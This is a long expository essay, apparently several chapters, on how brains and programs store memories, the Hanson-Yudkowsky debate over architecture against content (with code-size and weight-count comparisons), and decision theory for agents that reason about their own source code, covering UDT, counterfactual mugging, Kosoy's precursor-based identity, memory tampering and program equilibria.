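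Ryan's amnesic mice suggest that a drug of this sort may block access to a memory without erasing it. Later researchers found that a reminder does not always have this effect, and that old or strong memories are harder to disturb. But whether the drug in Nader's experiment erased the memory or blocked access to it, it did so only when the rat had just recalled that memory. So brains do not reliably read memories without disturbing them.

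### Store and processor

Koriat and Goldsmith count the proceduralist view of memory among the departures from the storehouse metaphor. Its supporters hold that the units in the brain that process information also retain it, with no separate store. On this view, a memory of a sentence is a by-product of understanding it. Supporters cite evidence that people recognise things better when the test requires the same kind of mental work as the original learning.

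Brain scans also suggest that a region that processes what people see helps them remember it. Epstein describes a 2016 study of people who had survived an emergency on a plane, in which recalling the event increased activity in several brain regions, including the visual cortex.

Different parts of the brain still do different jobs. In 1953 surgeons treated the epilepsy of a man known as H.M. by removing much of the hippocampus and the tissue around it from both sides of his brain. Afterwards he could hardly form any new memories of facts or events, though he could hold a conversation and remembered much of his earlier life. Over several days he also got better at drawing while looking in a mirror, without remembering that he had practised. Forming memories of events apparently depends on tissue that is not needed for conversation or manual skills. That falls well short of showing that the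 tissue is a separate memory store, since most of his older memories survived its removal.

The clearest case of storage and processing in the same place is the Purkinje cell, found in the cerebellum at the back of the brain. Purkinje cells help an animal learn to blink just before a puff of air reaches its eye. Fredrik Johansson and colleagues reported in 2014 that in ferrets such a cell can learn the timing by itself. They stimulated the fibres that lead directly to the cell and then, after a fixed delay of 150 to 300 milliseconds, stimulated another fibre that normally signals the puff. After training, the first signal alone made the cell stop firing for a period that matched the delay.

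The Purkinje cell seems to hold something that represents a length of time, which it uses to control its own firing. Most researchers had assumed that other cells supply the timing by sending signals that vary over the interval, and that the Purkinje cell only learns which signals to respond to. But when Johansson and colleagues gave the cell a signal with no useful variation and blocked the neighbouring cells that might have added some, the timed pause remained.

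Researchers have found no memory store separate from the processor in the parts of the brain they have been able to examine closely. Connectionist networks also lack one. A separate store could still exist elsewhere in the brain, but nobody has found one.

### Whether memories have addresses

In 2021, Carl Schoonover and colleagues tested whether the same brain cells respond to the same smell from week to week, as one would expect if a memory had a fixed physical address. They recorded cells in the part of the mouse cortex that receives signals about odours, and trained a simple program to identify the smell from the cells' activity. The activity distinguished the smells well on any one day, but a program trained on the first day's recordings did little better than guessing 32 days later, because different cells now responded. Pairing a smell with a shock did not stop this drift. Smelling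 the same odour every day slowed it, but it sped up again when the daily exposure ended.

Similar drift occurs in the hippocampus. In 2025 Jason Climer and colleagues tested whether slight changes in an animal's surroundings between recordings might explain it. They had mice run through a virtual maze, closely controlled what the mice saw and smelled, and found that the drift continued.

Drift counts against memories having fixed places, but a computer's addresses don't require fixed places either. Operating systems often move data and record its new location in a table, so a program can keep using the same address. The brain would need an equivalent of the table, or a way for the cells that use a signal to adjust as it drifts. The opposite extreme is the idea that memories have no location. Gomez-Marin (2022), in *Metaphors We Live By*, recalls a largely forgotten comparison of the brain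 to a hologram, in which each part could contain the whole. That idea fits poorly with the experiments on labelled cells, where it mattered which cells the researchers switched on.

In their 2009 book *Memory and the Computational Brain*, the psychologist Randy Gallistel and Adam King make the strongest case that brains must have something like addresses. They begin with what animals can do. A desert ant, for example, wanders in search of food and then heads straight home. If it has gone 10 metres east, 5 north and 4 west, it needs to know that it is 6 metres east and 5 north of the nest. Like the bit predictor, it can keep a running total and forget the path, but it must be able to read the total to set a course.

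Scrub jays need many such values. They hide food in many places, and in experiments by Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson they also took account of what they had hidden and when. Four hours after hiding worms and peanuts, the birds looked for the worms, which they prefer. After 124 hours, when the worms would have gone bad, birds that had learned that worms spoil looked for the peanuts.

Suppose a jay has hidden a worm 3 metres north of a tree and is standing 4 metres east of the tree. If it can read both positions, it can subtract one from the other to work out that the worm is 4 metres west and 3 metres north of it, or 5 metres away. A bird that had only learned habits would need a separate habit for every place it might be standing. Gallistel and King argue that an animal can do such calculations only if its brain can store a value, retrieve it and pass it to whatever does the arithmetic.

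They do not believe changed synapses can supply this. The strength of a synapse may depend on how often two events occurred together, how far apart they were and how long ago they happened, but one can't work out any of these from the strength alone. The bit predictor's answer has the same defect, since different counts can produce it. Gallistel has suggested that the brain stores values in molecules inside cells. As evidence, he cites the timed Purkinje cell and Ryan's mice, whose memory outlasted the strengthening of their synapses.

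One reply is that a brain can hold a running total in continuing activity. Fruit flies have a ring of cells in which a patch of activity moves around as the fly turns, tracking the fly's direction even in the dark. This kind of activity may well explain the ant's memory, but it is a less promising explanation for the jay's, because the jay has to remember its hiding places for days or longer while its brain does other things.

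Another reply is that synapses can do more together than one at a time. The physicist John Hopfield described a simple example in 1982, in which part of a memory is enough to recover the rest. Take four units, each with the value +1 or −1, and let the pattern to store be + + − −. Set each connection to the product of the two values it joins, so that the connection between units 1 and 2 is +1 and the one between units 1 and 3 is −1. Now start the network at − + − −, with the first unit wrong. Unit 1 multiplies the value of each other unit by the connection to it and adds up the results:

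(1 × 1) + (−1 × −1) + (−1 × −1) = 3

The sum is positive, so unit 1 changes to + and the pattern is complete. Nothing had to specify where the pattern was.

Storing a second pattern, + − + −, means adding its products to the same connections. The connection between units 1 and 2 goes from 1 to 0, the value it would have if the network had stored nothing. Both patterns are still stable once the network reaches them, but from − + − − the network now settles on − + − + if unit 4 changes before unit 1. Larger networks can hold more patterns before they make errors, but storing a new pattern still alters the connections that hold the old ones.

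I think completing a pattern can supply a number to a calculation, though Gallistel and King could object that these are different things. Part of the pattern can serve as a label that works as an address. If the first few units identify a hiding place and the rest give its position, then setting the first few brings up the position. So synapses could in principle provide what Gallistel and King require, and the remaining question is whether any brain uses them this way.

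Some evidence comes from chickadees, which also hide food. Selmaan Chettih and colleagues reported in 2024 that each time a bird hid a seed, a small set of cells in its hippocampus fired briefly. The pattern was different for each seed, even when two hiding places were close together, and it returned when the bird came back for that seed. They called these patterns barcodes and compared them to the codes that computers use to identify items. A barcode could be a label that brings back the rest of the memory, or it could be another part of the memory that returns with the rest. Producing a barcode artificially and seeing whether the bird goes to the matching hiding place would help to decide between these. Until someone does that, it remains undecided whether brains have addresses in the sense that Gallistel and King need, although fixed physical addresses look unlikely.

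## How much of a mind is in its starting program, 2008–2026

Animals gain abilities after birth, and machines gain them through training. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about how much of a machine's final ability has to be in its design from the start. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints their blog posts and the transcript of a debate they held in person in 2011.

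Yudkowsky and Hanson mainly debated whether a single AI could improve itself so fast that it overtook the rest of the world within weeks. Yudkowsky thought it could. Hanson thought a machine in somebody's basement, starting with almost no knowledge, would stay far behind a world that already had a great deal. In 2011 Hanson suggested they disagreed partly because he put more weight on content and Yudkowsky put more on architecture. Content is whatever a mind has accumulated, such as facts, routines and strategies. Architecture is its general design, a looser idea than Pylyshyn's functional architecture.

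### Content against architecture

Hanson compared a mind to New York. Someone could build a better-planned city in the desert, but few people would move there, because a city's value comes mostly from the many people already in it and the specific things they do. He also cited Douglas Lenat, whose 1980s program Eurisko could modify itself. It improved for a while and then stalled. Lenat concluded that it had too little knowledge and went on to build Cyc, a huge database of everyday facts that people entered by hand. Hanson expected that if Lenat was right about the value of knowledge, serious AI projects would import Cyc's knowledge.

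Yudkowsky replied that Cyc contained almost no knowledge. He proposed replacing all the English names in an AI with random labels to see what it could still do. The chess program Deep Blue would play as well as before, but Cyc's statements about the world would turn out to be empty. Hanson answered that the same replacement would ruin anyone's ability to hold a conversation. Yudkowsky then gave a better example of why a mind needs the right architecture before it can take in content. One can train a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "is capital of" and "France", but one can't explain to it that Paris is the capital of France.

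Yudkowsky thought a fairly small change in brain architecture had let people outcompete every other animal. He guessed that AI needed about ten more deep insights, and that a human-level mind could run on a 2008 desktop computer. Hanson, in *Debating Yudkowsky*, explained human success by culture instead. Language let people pass on what they had learned, and once there was enough culture, it kept growing. But chimpanzees raised in human homes have not picked up human language, so something in the starting brain must matter, even if it is a small part of what an adult human has.

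### Who was closer

In 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without any human games. It reached a superhuman level in three days. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted this as evidence for his side because the program had a simpler architecture than its predecessors and did better without centuries of human Go knowledge. Hanson replied that he had always expected narrow tools to make quick progress without much content. Go suits this kind of learning unusually well because a program that has the rules can generate as much practice as it needs.

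Language models fit Hanson's view better. They became broadly capable by training on enormous amounts of human writing, with far more computing power than a 2008 desktop had. In 2011 Hanson had predicted that the abilities of future superintelligences would come mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources". But he was wrong about Cyc. Nobody typed the content into these models fact by fact, and a single fairly simple design, the transformer, learned to translate, program and answer questions. Yudkowsky later wrote that reality had gone even further than he had argued, because systems with such simple architectures could generalise so widely. He had not expected more computing power to achieve so much without an AI that redesigned itself.

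The two also disagreed about whether AIs would share what they learned. Yudkowsky expected sharing to be difficult even between AIs of the same design, because each would form its own concepts. Hanson expected designs to converge, which would make sharing easier. Designs did converge, and engineers can sometimes combine two networks by averaging their weights. But averaging usually works only if both started from the same partly trained network, and developers still train many models from scratch.

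Some later readers thought that modern AI contradicted both men, and that neither had drawn a clear line between architecture and content. A data structure that suits only one task could count as either, and a neural network's weights were just as hard to place in Pylyshyn's division.

The debate did not separate how much of a finished mind is learned from how hard it is to write a program that can learn it. The evidence from language models supports Hanson on the first question. On the second, it supports Yudkowsky if difficulty means the length of the program, but less clearly if it means finding the right program, since researchers needed many small improvements as well as a few large ideas.

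### Counting code and weights

One reader of the debate proposed measuring architecture by the size of a system's source code, in the narrow sense, and content by the size of the trained model. If 500 lines were enough to start a general intelligence, the code would leave little room for gradual improvements, and a sudden jump in ability would be more plausible. If the shortest such program took up gigabytes, progress would probably come in small pieces, as Hanson expected.

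Karpathy (2025) published *nanochat*, a small open program that covers every step from raw text to a working chatbot and takes about $100 of computing to run. Willison (2025) called a sample of the chatbot's conversation "almost coherent". The program has 333,989 characters in 44 files, about a third of a megabyte. In *nanochat*, a description of another run of the program, HarleyCooper (2025) counts 560,988,160 weights in the model. At two bytes each, they take up 1.12 gigabytes, about 3,360 times as much as the program.

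This leaves out the training text, about 24 gigabytes in HarleyCooper's run, and the software libraries. *nanochat* relies on PyTorch, a large library that does the arithmetic and works out how to adjust the weights, and critics of the proposal pointed out that such libraries do much of the work. But most of a library's code may not be needed for learning as such. Karpathy's *microgpt* trains a tiny model of the same general kind in 200 lines of ordinary Python, without any libraries, and he describes everything else as efficiency. Even those 200 lines need a Python interpreter and a computer to run on, and they would be far too slow for a model the size of *nanochat*'s.

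For a very large model, only the weights are easy to count. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly all of them weights. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that the company also published a technical report and three pieces of training infrastructure. These are not a complete training program, so the size of the code is a guess. At two bytes each, the weights take up 5.6 terabytes. If the training code came to 100 megabytes, about 300 times as much as *nanochat*, the weights would still be 56,000 times larger. At half a byte each, a common way of saving space, they would be 14,000 times larger. Neither figure includes the training data, the libraries or the code for failed experiments.

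These ratios don't measure how much the models learned. *nanochat* has as many weights before training, when they contain nothing from the training text. Changing its depth setting from 20 layers to 32 raises the number of weights to 1.9 billion, although the program barely changes. Engineers can often shrink a trained network to a tenth of its size with little loss. The epiplexity measure was an attempt to count only what training adds, but its value depends on the observer's computing power.

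### Short rules with long results

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students can understand those lines. After training, the network has millions of weights, and even someone who can inspect every one can't usefully explain how it tells a cat from a dog.

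Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to avoid ever losing. People have spent centuries writing books on how to play Go well, and nobody has found a short set of rules that works. Lillicrap and Kording think most of what people know is more like Go. For example, people know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, and that children and clowns often carry them. One can't derive such facts from a short formula, so a system that knows many of them has to be large.

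Lillicrap and Kording conclude that neuroscientists should ask how brains develop and learn before trying to describe what an adult's connections do. The advice is reasonable, but even if the facts a system holds can't be compressed, there may be a short account of how it uses them. For example, a few sentences can explain how to look up a word in a long dictionary. Lillicrap and Kording accept that someone may eventually find a useful way to describe trained networks.

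Their argument about brains also depends on the brain's starting rules being short. They point out that human DNA holds at most about 6 billion bits, much of it redundant, and that most of its roughly 20,000 genes don't concern the brain. That maximum is still more than 2,000 times the size of *nanochat*'s code.

### The genome as a starting program

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so takes two bits, for a total of about 775 megabytes. An adult brain has roughly 86 billion nerve cells and a hundred trillion synapses. Identifying one cell among 86 billion takes about 37 bits, so listing the receiving cell for every synapse would take about 460 terabytes, or about 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

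The genome can't list the brain's connections one by one, but it could specify connections through short rules, so experience need not supply everything the genome doesn't list. For example, one sentence can describe a square grid of a million cells, each connected to its four nearest neighbours, whereas a list of those connections would take about 10 megabytes, at 20 bits for each of 4 million entries. Chance also contributes, since genetically identical animals raised in the same conditions still differ in their wiring.

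The count also leaves out culture. A critic of the proposal to count bits argued that the information people use in education should count for humans much as training data does for machines. A person born 50,000 years ago probably had nearly the same starting program as someone born today, but grew up with very different knowledge. Hanson made a similar point when he imagined people with better brains living alone in a forest. He thought the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because it had accumulated so much more.

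In 2010 the inventor Ray Kurzweil used the size of the genome to estimate how complex the brain's design is. He started from about 800 million bytes and estimated that compression would reduce this to 50 million, because the genome is so repetitive. He assigned half of that to the brain, which left 25 million bytes, or about a million lines of code. Yudkowsky made a similar argument in 2011. He said that at least 90% of the genome was junk, and that the brain was not very complicated compared with the operating system Windows Vista.

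The biologist PZ Myers objected that the genome contains instructions for making proteins, and conditions that determine when and where cells make them, but no design for the brain. A brain grows only as cells divide, move and respond to their neighbours, so anyone deriving a brain from the genome would have to simulate all of that. Kurzweil replied that he was estimating how much information a brain's design contains before it learns anything, and had never proposed to build a brain by reading the genome.

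Kurzweil's limit still holds in a weaker form despite this objection. The genome needs a living cell to run, much as *nanochat* needs PyTorch and a computer, and the 775 megabytes don't include the cell. The egg and the womb also add some information, though genes direct the making of most of a cell's machinery. But Myers was right about how hard the program would be to understand. We can't tell from a limit on a program's length how long it takes to run or how hard it is to understand, and a million lines of unknown code whose smallest steps include protein folding would be much harder to work with than a million lines of ordinary software.

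### The genomic bottleneck

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that the genome's small size shapes what animals can be born knowing. Many animals do complicated things too early to have learned them. A foal can walk within hours of birth, and young spiders can hunt without lessons. Genes must therefore supply much of the wiring for these abilities, but in most animals with large brains the genome is too small to specify every connection. Zador called this constraint the genomic bottleneck and concluded that genomes must contain rules for wiring. He suggested that the bottleneck might even be useful, because rules short enough to fit in the genome would tend to work in more than one situation.

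Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tried this with artificial networks in 2024. A small network, standing in for the genome, received labels for two units of a much larger network and calculated the weight of the connection between them. Repeating this for every pair produced the whole large network. The researchers trained the small network so that the large one would work well without any learning of its own. In some cases the large network did nearly as well as a fully trained one, even though the small network that produced it was hundreds of times smaller. On harder problems, networks built this way were better at learning new tasks. The experiment shows that a short description can produce useful wiring, but it doesn't show that real genomes work in a similar way.

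Dániel Barabási and colleagues ran a test on living animals, also in 2024. Young zebrafish turn and swim along with a moving pattern, which helps them hold their position in a current. The researchers raised some fish in a drug that stops nerve cells firing, so that neither sights nor the brain's own activity could shape the wiring. Once the researchers washed out the drug, the fish swam in the correct direction 75 to 90% of the time. At least for this behaviour, the brain had assembled a working circuit without any practice.

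### A simulated fly

In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of almost the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, with more than 125,000 nerve cells and about 50 million synapses. Every cell in the model follows the same rule. It adds up the signals it receives, and the total fades if no more arrive. If the total passes a threshold, the cell fires and returns to its resting level. Its effect on another cell depends on how many synapses connect them and whether it excites or inhibits other cells. The researchers took the connections from a wiring map based on electron-microscope images of a real fly's brain.

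When the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing cells, activity spread to the cells that make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed. Switching on touch-sensing cells in the antennae activated a separate circuit that makes a fly groom them. They also used the model to predict which other cells would trigger feeding, and confirmed most of the predictions they tested in live flies. The model is a drastic simplification. It has no learning or hormones, its cells are silent until stimulated, and it reproduces only a few reflexes.

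In the simulator, the rule is the program and the wiring map is data. The map contains nearly everything specific to flies, so its role is like that of a chatbot's weights. But flies don't have to learn to feed on sugar, and Philipp Schlegel and colleagues found in 2024 that most of the strong connections in one fly's brain also appear in another's. Much of the map therefore seems to come from genes shaped by natural selection over millions of years, whereas a chatbot's weights come from its training text.

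A count in bits would not show this difference, because a list of synapses and a file of weights can be the same size whatever produced them. To find out where a fly's wiring came from, researchers have to change the genes or the experience and see whether the wiring changes too. Barabási and colleagues took this approach with young zebrafish by silencing their brains.

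## Agents that reason about their own source code, 2009–2026

Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, includes cases where an agent knows that others have read or copied its program. Such an agent has to work out what its choice determines besides its own action, so it needs to know what counts as its program.

The standard example is Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor, usually called Omega, puts $1,000 in an open box, and puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it predicts that the player will take just the closed box. The player then takes either both boxes or only the closed one. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the player's choice cannot change what is already in them.

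Suppose Omega made its prediction by running a copy of the player's program. If the player takes only the closed box, the copy did too, so Omega filled the box. But this argument works only if the copy and the player run the same program on the same input. If Omega made its copy a year ago and the player has learned a lot since, that may no longer be true.

### Source code and memories as separate things

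In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2009) divided an agent into its source code and a string of bits representing all its memories and sensory input. The agent has to choose an output. The proposal became known as updateless decision theory (UDT).

S is source code in the wide sense because it determines what the agent will do with every X it might receive. For the bit predictor, S would be the updating rule and X would be the ten bits, so copies A and B have the same S but a different X.

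Dai's agent considers what would follow if its program S, given input X, returned output Y. Every program that runs S on X, including a predictor's simulation, would then get Y. A program with different code would also get Y if it always gives the same outputs as S. Dai treats the physical world as one large program that runs S at certain points. The agent starts with a list of programs that the world might be and preferences about how each should run. It estimates how these programs would run for each possible output, then chooses the output with the best average result.

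Dai left two large problems open. He had no method for assigning probabilities to mathematical facts that an agent hasn't had time to work out, so he assumed a subroutine for "mathematical intuition". He also had no way to translate people's preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

To find S in the world, the agent needs a copy of its own text. A program can't simply contain its full text in quotation marks, because the quoted text would have to contain the quotation, and so on without end. A trick called quining avoids this by using one passage twice, as in this English version:

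Write out the next phrase twice, with quotation marks round the second copy: "Write out the next phrase twice, with quotation marks round the second copy:"

Anyone who follows the instruction reproduces all of it. They use the phrase once as a direction and once as data, like Suber's sheets of paper.

An agent whose S never changes can still learn. In one of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent gives a probability that the ball will be red, and it is scored on its accuracy. The rule with the best average score over all possible orders of the balls is to divide the number of red balls left by the total number left. The agent starts at 1/2, goes to 4/9 after a red ball and to 3/8 after another. It gives the same answers as someone who revises their beliefs after every draw, although it only applies a fixed rule to a longer X.

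### Counterfactual mugging

In other problems, such as counterfactual mugging, the two ways of treating an observation lead to different choices. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The agent starts with $100, and the coin has landed heads.

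Dai wrote this as a short program that calls S with the input "heads". With a perfect predictor, the agent's final balance is as follows.

| What S does on "heads" | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuses | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Dai's agent pays. If the predictor is equally reliable about agents that pay and agents that refuse, paying gives a higher average payoff as long as the predictor is right more than 50.5% of the time.

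An agent that reasons only from having seen heads compares losing $100 with losing nothing, and refuses to pay. It ignores the $10,000 because the coin didn't land tails. Dai's agent treats "heads" as an input, and no input removes a world from the list it started with, so the world where the coin lands tails keeps its probability of one half.

Specialising S to the input "heads" doesn't change its outputs, so the new program would still pay. An engineer who wants an agent that refuses has to change its basic assumptions. For example, she could build an agent after the toss that assumes the coin landed heads. Its list would then contain only the heads world, where paying loses $100 and gains nothing.

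Those assumptions belong to the agent's prior, the probabilities it assigns before it has any evidence. In a discussion of how to write such agents, one commenter said that a prior over possible states of the world is clearly part of the agent, not a parameter passed to it. That seems right, since Dai's agent could choose differently on the same X if it had a different prior.

If the prior is part of the agent, however, the same fact can belong to either the agent's code or X. The engineer can write the result of an earlier coin toss into the code, while a toss the agent watches goes into X. The verdict on the $100 depends on which of these happened. The starting point is clear enough for a program that somebody switches on, but not for a person, because most of the assumptions an adult reasons from come from experience.

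### Whether an agent's origin is part of its identity

An agent that identifies itself by its source code regards every copy of that code as itself, however the copy came to exist. In *Identity and quining in UDT*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 17 March 2015 under the name Squark, Vanessa Kosoy argued that this is a mistake. Someone who builds an AI into a robot knows where the AI is, and so has no reason to let it mistake another machine for itself just because the code matches. Kosoy proposed that an agent should define itself by its origin, meaning the programmer or earlier program that produced it.

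Kosoy's main example, which she called the UDT anti-Newcomb problem, changes one detail of Newcomb's problem. Omega now fills the closed box if a UDT agent would take only that box, whoever the real player is. A UDT agent finds its own program in Omega's simulation, so it treats this as the ordinary problem, takes one box and gets $1,000,000. An agent that follows causal decision theory takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000, because Omega simulated a UDT agent instead of this player and so filled the closed box. Kosoy added that a UDT agent facing this problem would choose to rewrite itself if it could, which suggests a weakness in UDT as a theory of how to choose well.

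Kosoy used "precursor" for whoever or whatever wrote the agent. Her agent works out which program the precursor would have done best to write, then acts as that program would. In the UDT anti-Newcomb problem, the closed box will be full whatever the precursor writes, so the precursor does best to write an agent that takes both boxes. She used "XDT" for the correct decision theory, whatever its details turn out to be. If Omega simulates XDT instead of UDT, the precursor again has no influence over the closed box, so XDT takes both boxes. Omega therefore leaves the closed box empty, and no player can get more than $1,000.

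| Whom Omega simulates | UDT agent gets | Causal agent gets | XDT agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| A UDT agent | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 |
| An XDT agent | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

This idea was hard to turn into a formula. An agent that thinks about what its precursor might have written may suspect that the precursor wrote something much like the program in Omega's simulation. That restores the link between the player and the simulation that Kosoy wanted to remove. She fixed this by having the agent imagine that the precursor had written a table with an output for every input. For a realistic agent the table would be astronomically large, so she replaced it with a time-limited search over programs.

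Some commenters thought the same reasoning would discredit every method of choosing, because one can always invent a problem that penalizes only that method. For example, a proton beam might destroy any computer that starts to run the method. Kosoy answered that the beam responds to the program itself, whereas in her problem the payoff depends only on which boxes the agent takes. No theory can do well in every world, but one might do as well as possible in all worlds where the payoff depends only on the agent's decisions.

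Kosoy also considered an Omega that simulates XDT and fines any player who makes the same choice. If XDT gave every option the same chance, Omega's simulation would match all players equally often, and none would do better than XDT. A commenter objected that Omega could predict the probabilities and punish players based on those. Kosoy replied that in the hardest version the agent would need random bits that all its copies share and Omega can't see.

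Another commenter, Manfred, asked why XDT should settle for $1,000 when Omega simulates XDT. If XDT took one box, the simulation would too, the closed box would be full, and the agent would get $1,000,000. Kosoy replied that the correct theory is the one a rational precursor would build. By that standard, XDT can't take one box, because if it did, a precursor could do better by building an agent that took both and collected $1,001,000. Neither commenter was obviously judging the wrong thing. Manfred was judging the method of choosing, which determines both the player's choice and the simulation's, while Kosoy was judging the precursor's choice, which determines only the player's.

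Agents that recognise their own code can cooperate with their copies, and one commenter expected Kosoy's agents to lose this ability. Kosoy replied that two agents would still cooperate if their precursors were in matching situations, because what one precursor wrote would determine what the other wrote. She said they would refuse only if their code matched by coincidence. Dai raised the case of an AI built by people that meets one built by aliens. On Kosoy's approach, whether the first should cooperate depends on how closely the two designers' reasoning was linked, and Dai agreed that this makes sense.

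An agent's origin doesn't help predict what it will do once its program and input are known. Kosoy argues for including the origin because the program doesn't determine which other things in the world depend on the same decision. Her argument is therefore about what an agent should regard as itself, and S remains a complete description of the agent's behaviour. She admitted that she had no realistic situation in mind when she invented the problem.

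### How much of two agents has to match

Complete copies of a mind are rare, but people who have never met often make the same choice. In *Notes on Can you control the past*, a set of comments to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, Nate Soares argues that cooperation between separate agents requires only that their decision algorithms match. A decision algorithm in this sense is much smaller than a whole mind, which includes everything it has learned and seen.

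Soares imagines a weaker predictor called Omicron. It can't predict what picture someone will draw, because that depends on many details of the person's life and mood, but it can easily predict whether they will take one box in Newcomb's problem. Similarly, two people who recognise the same simple game may do the same short calculation and reach the same answer, though they would probably fail if they also had to draw identical pictures. Soares adds that if someone is still hesitating over Newcomb's problem, their choice depends much more on their personality and recent reading, so a predictor would have to know much more about them.

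The bit predictor is an exact example of this. Copies A and B disagree about the next bit, but asked whether their estimates will rise after another 1, both say yes, because another 1 raises every copy's estimate, whatever its counts. Two agents with the same S must make the same choice when S gives the same output for both their inputs. It always does when the inputs are identical or differ only in ways that don't affect the answer.

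This settles part of the dispute over whether agents with the same source code must choose alike. If source code means S, they must choose alike on particular questions but not in general. If it also includes X, they must always choose alike unless they use chance, but hardly any two agents outside a thought experiment would have the same source code.

### Identical code with different goals

Two copies of an agent can follow the same instruction and still come into conflict. In *Two agents can have the same source code and optimise different utility functions*, Skalse (2018) describes an agent whose goal is to gain resources. If two copies share an environment, each will try to control the resources itself. A utility function assigns a number to each state of the world according to how desirable it is, so the copies have different utility functions because they are pushing the world towards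 different states.

The AI safety researcher Robert Miles explained in a comment that the code in effect contains the word "I". It directs each copy to maximise what "I" control, and "I" refers to a different machine in each copy. The code doesn't rank states of the world until someone specifies which machine is running it. Another commenter pointed out that the code doesn't have to mention the agent explicitly. An agent that learns from rewards will pursue its own reward signal, and each copy's signal is physically separate.

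The user cousin_it objected that very intelligent agents wouldn't stay in this position. Before they observed anything, both copies would reason identically, and neither would know which copy it was, so each would adopt a goal that gave weight to both. Suppose each copy can gain $10 by destroying $30 that belongs to the other. A copy that thinks only of itself would do it, but a copy that doesn't yet know which one it is can see that if both do it, each ends up $20 worse off, so it prefers a rule against it.

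Skalse answered that any agents with different goals have a reason to make such a deal if it leaves them better off than fighting would, so the point doesn't apply only to copies. Chris van Merwijk added that an agent might not know it had copies, or might be unable to change its own code before it had observed something. These replies seem sound for agents that start out selfish and learn about the world gradually. The objection applies better to an ideal UDT agent, as cousin_it accepted.

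In the counterfactual mugging, Dai's agent ignored what it had seen when deciding which possible worlds to care about. Here the corresponding fact is which copy the agent is. The two copies share one goal if that fact is input, but have separate goals if it is built into what each copy wants.

### A memory that the world can rewrite

Dai's agent takes X as given, but an agent's memories are stored in the world, where other things can alter them. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, studied this with a model in which the world can rewrite an agent's memory but not its code. They protected the code to study the memory problem alone, and dealt with changes to code in other papers.

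At each step the agent chooses an action, and the world then supplies the agent's entire next memory. The world may just add the latest action and observation to the previous memory, or it may supply anything else. Orseau and Ring call a history counterfeit if it has the wrong number of steps or the world has changed earlier entries.

One proof shows that a deterministic agent, one that always does the same thing with the same memory, can detect some counterfeit histories.

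1. The agent's history lists what it observed and what it did at each step.
2. The agent can run its own program on the recorded observations and work out what it would have done at each step.
3. If a recorded action differs from the calculated one, the agent never took that action in those circumstances, so the history is counterfeit.

For example, an agent that always presses the left button after a green light can reject a history in which it saw a green light and then pressed the right button.

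The test catches only careless forgeries. Someone who has the agent's program can invent observations, run the program on them and record the actions it gives. A world can also forge a history without inventing much. For example, it can record ten steps accurately, delete the last five, change the last remaining observation, and repeat. After 100 steps, the history contains 50 entries and the world has tampered with it ten times, yet every recorded action is one the agent would have taken.

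An agent with a reliable clock would notice the missing steps, but Orseau and Ring argue that some agents would still be easy to deceive. An agent that tries to predict its observations, or one that seeks rewards, may settle into behavior that a world can compute. The world can then switch indefinitely between two false histories of the right length. An agent that keeps looking for new knowledge should be harder to fool, because no world can go on predicting its actions. Orseau and Ring don't fully prove these claims, and they point out a gap in the argument about knowledge-seeking agents.

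They also prove that in some worlds an agent that acts at random does better than every deterministic agent.

1. After the agent's first action, the world replaces its memory with a fixed message, "no reward".
2. The agent presses a button. The world notes which one and supplies the same message again.
3. From then on, the world gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent presses the other button. If the agent presses the noted button, it gets nothing, and its memory is "no reward" again.

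A deterministic agent always presses the same button when its memory is "no reward", and the world gives no reward for that button. The agent's memory therefore stays the same, so it presses that button forever and its average reward is 0. An agent that tosses a coin at each step presses the other button half the time, so its average reward approaches 1/2. With n buttons the average would be 1 − 1/n. Orseau and Ring print 1/n, which is the same for two buttons, and the error doesn't affect the theorem.

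Greater intelligence doesn't help the deterministic agent, because the world erases the evidence of each failure. With a safe memory, the agent would notice a run of failures and try the other button. The random agent succeeds because the world doesn't control the source of its coin tosses.

In this model, the code is whatever the world can't change, which clearly separates it from memory. The agent can trust its code and use it to check its memory, which it can't trust. But this separation is an assumption of the model. In an ordinary computer, someone who can rewrite the memory can often rewrite the program as well.

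### Programs that read each other

Game theorists have studied agents that read each other's programs before they act. Their usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) set the payoffs at 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets −1. A player therefore gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other player does.

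In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz changed the game so that each player submits a program, which receives the other program's text as input. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program. One of Tennenholtz's programs, now known as CliqueBot, cooperates if the other text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots cooperate and get 2 each. If one player switches to any other program, the remaining CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 0, so the pair is an equilibrium.

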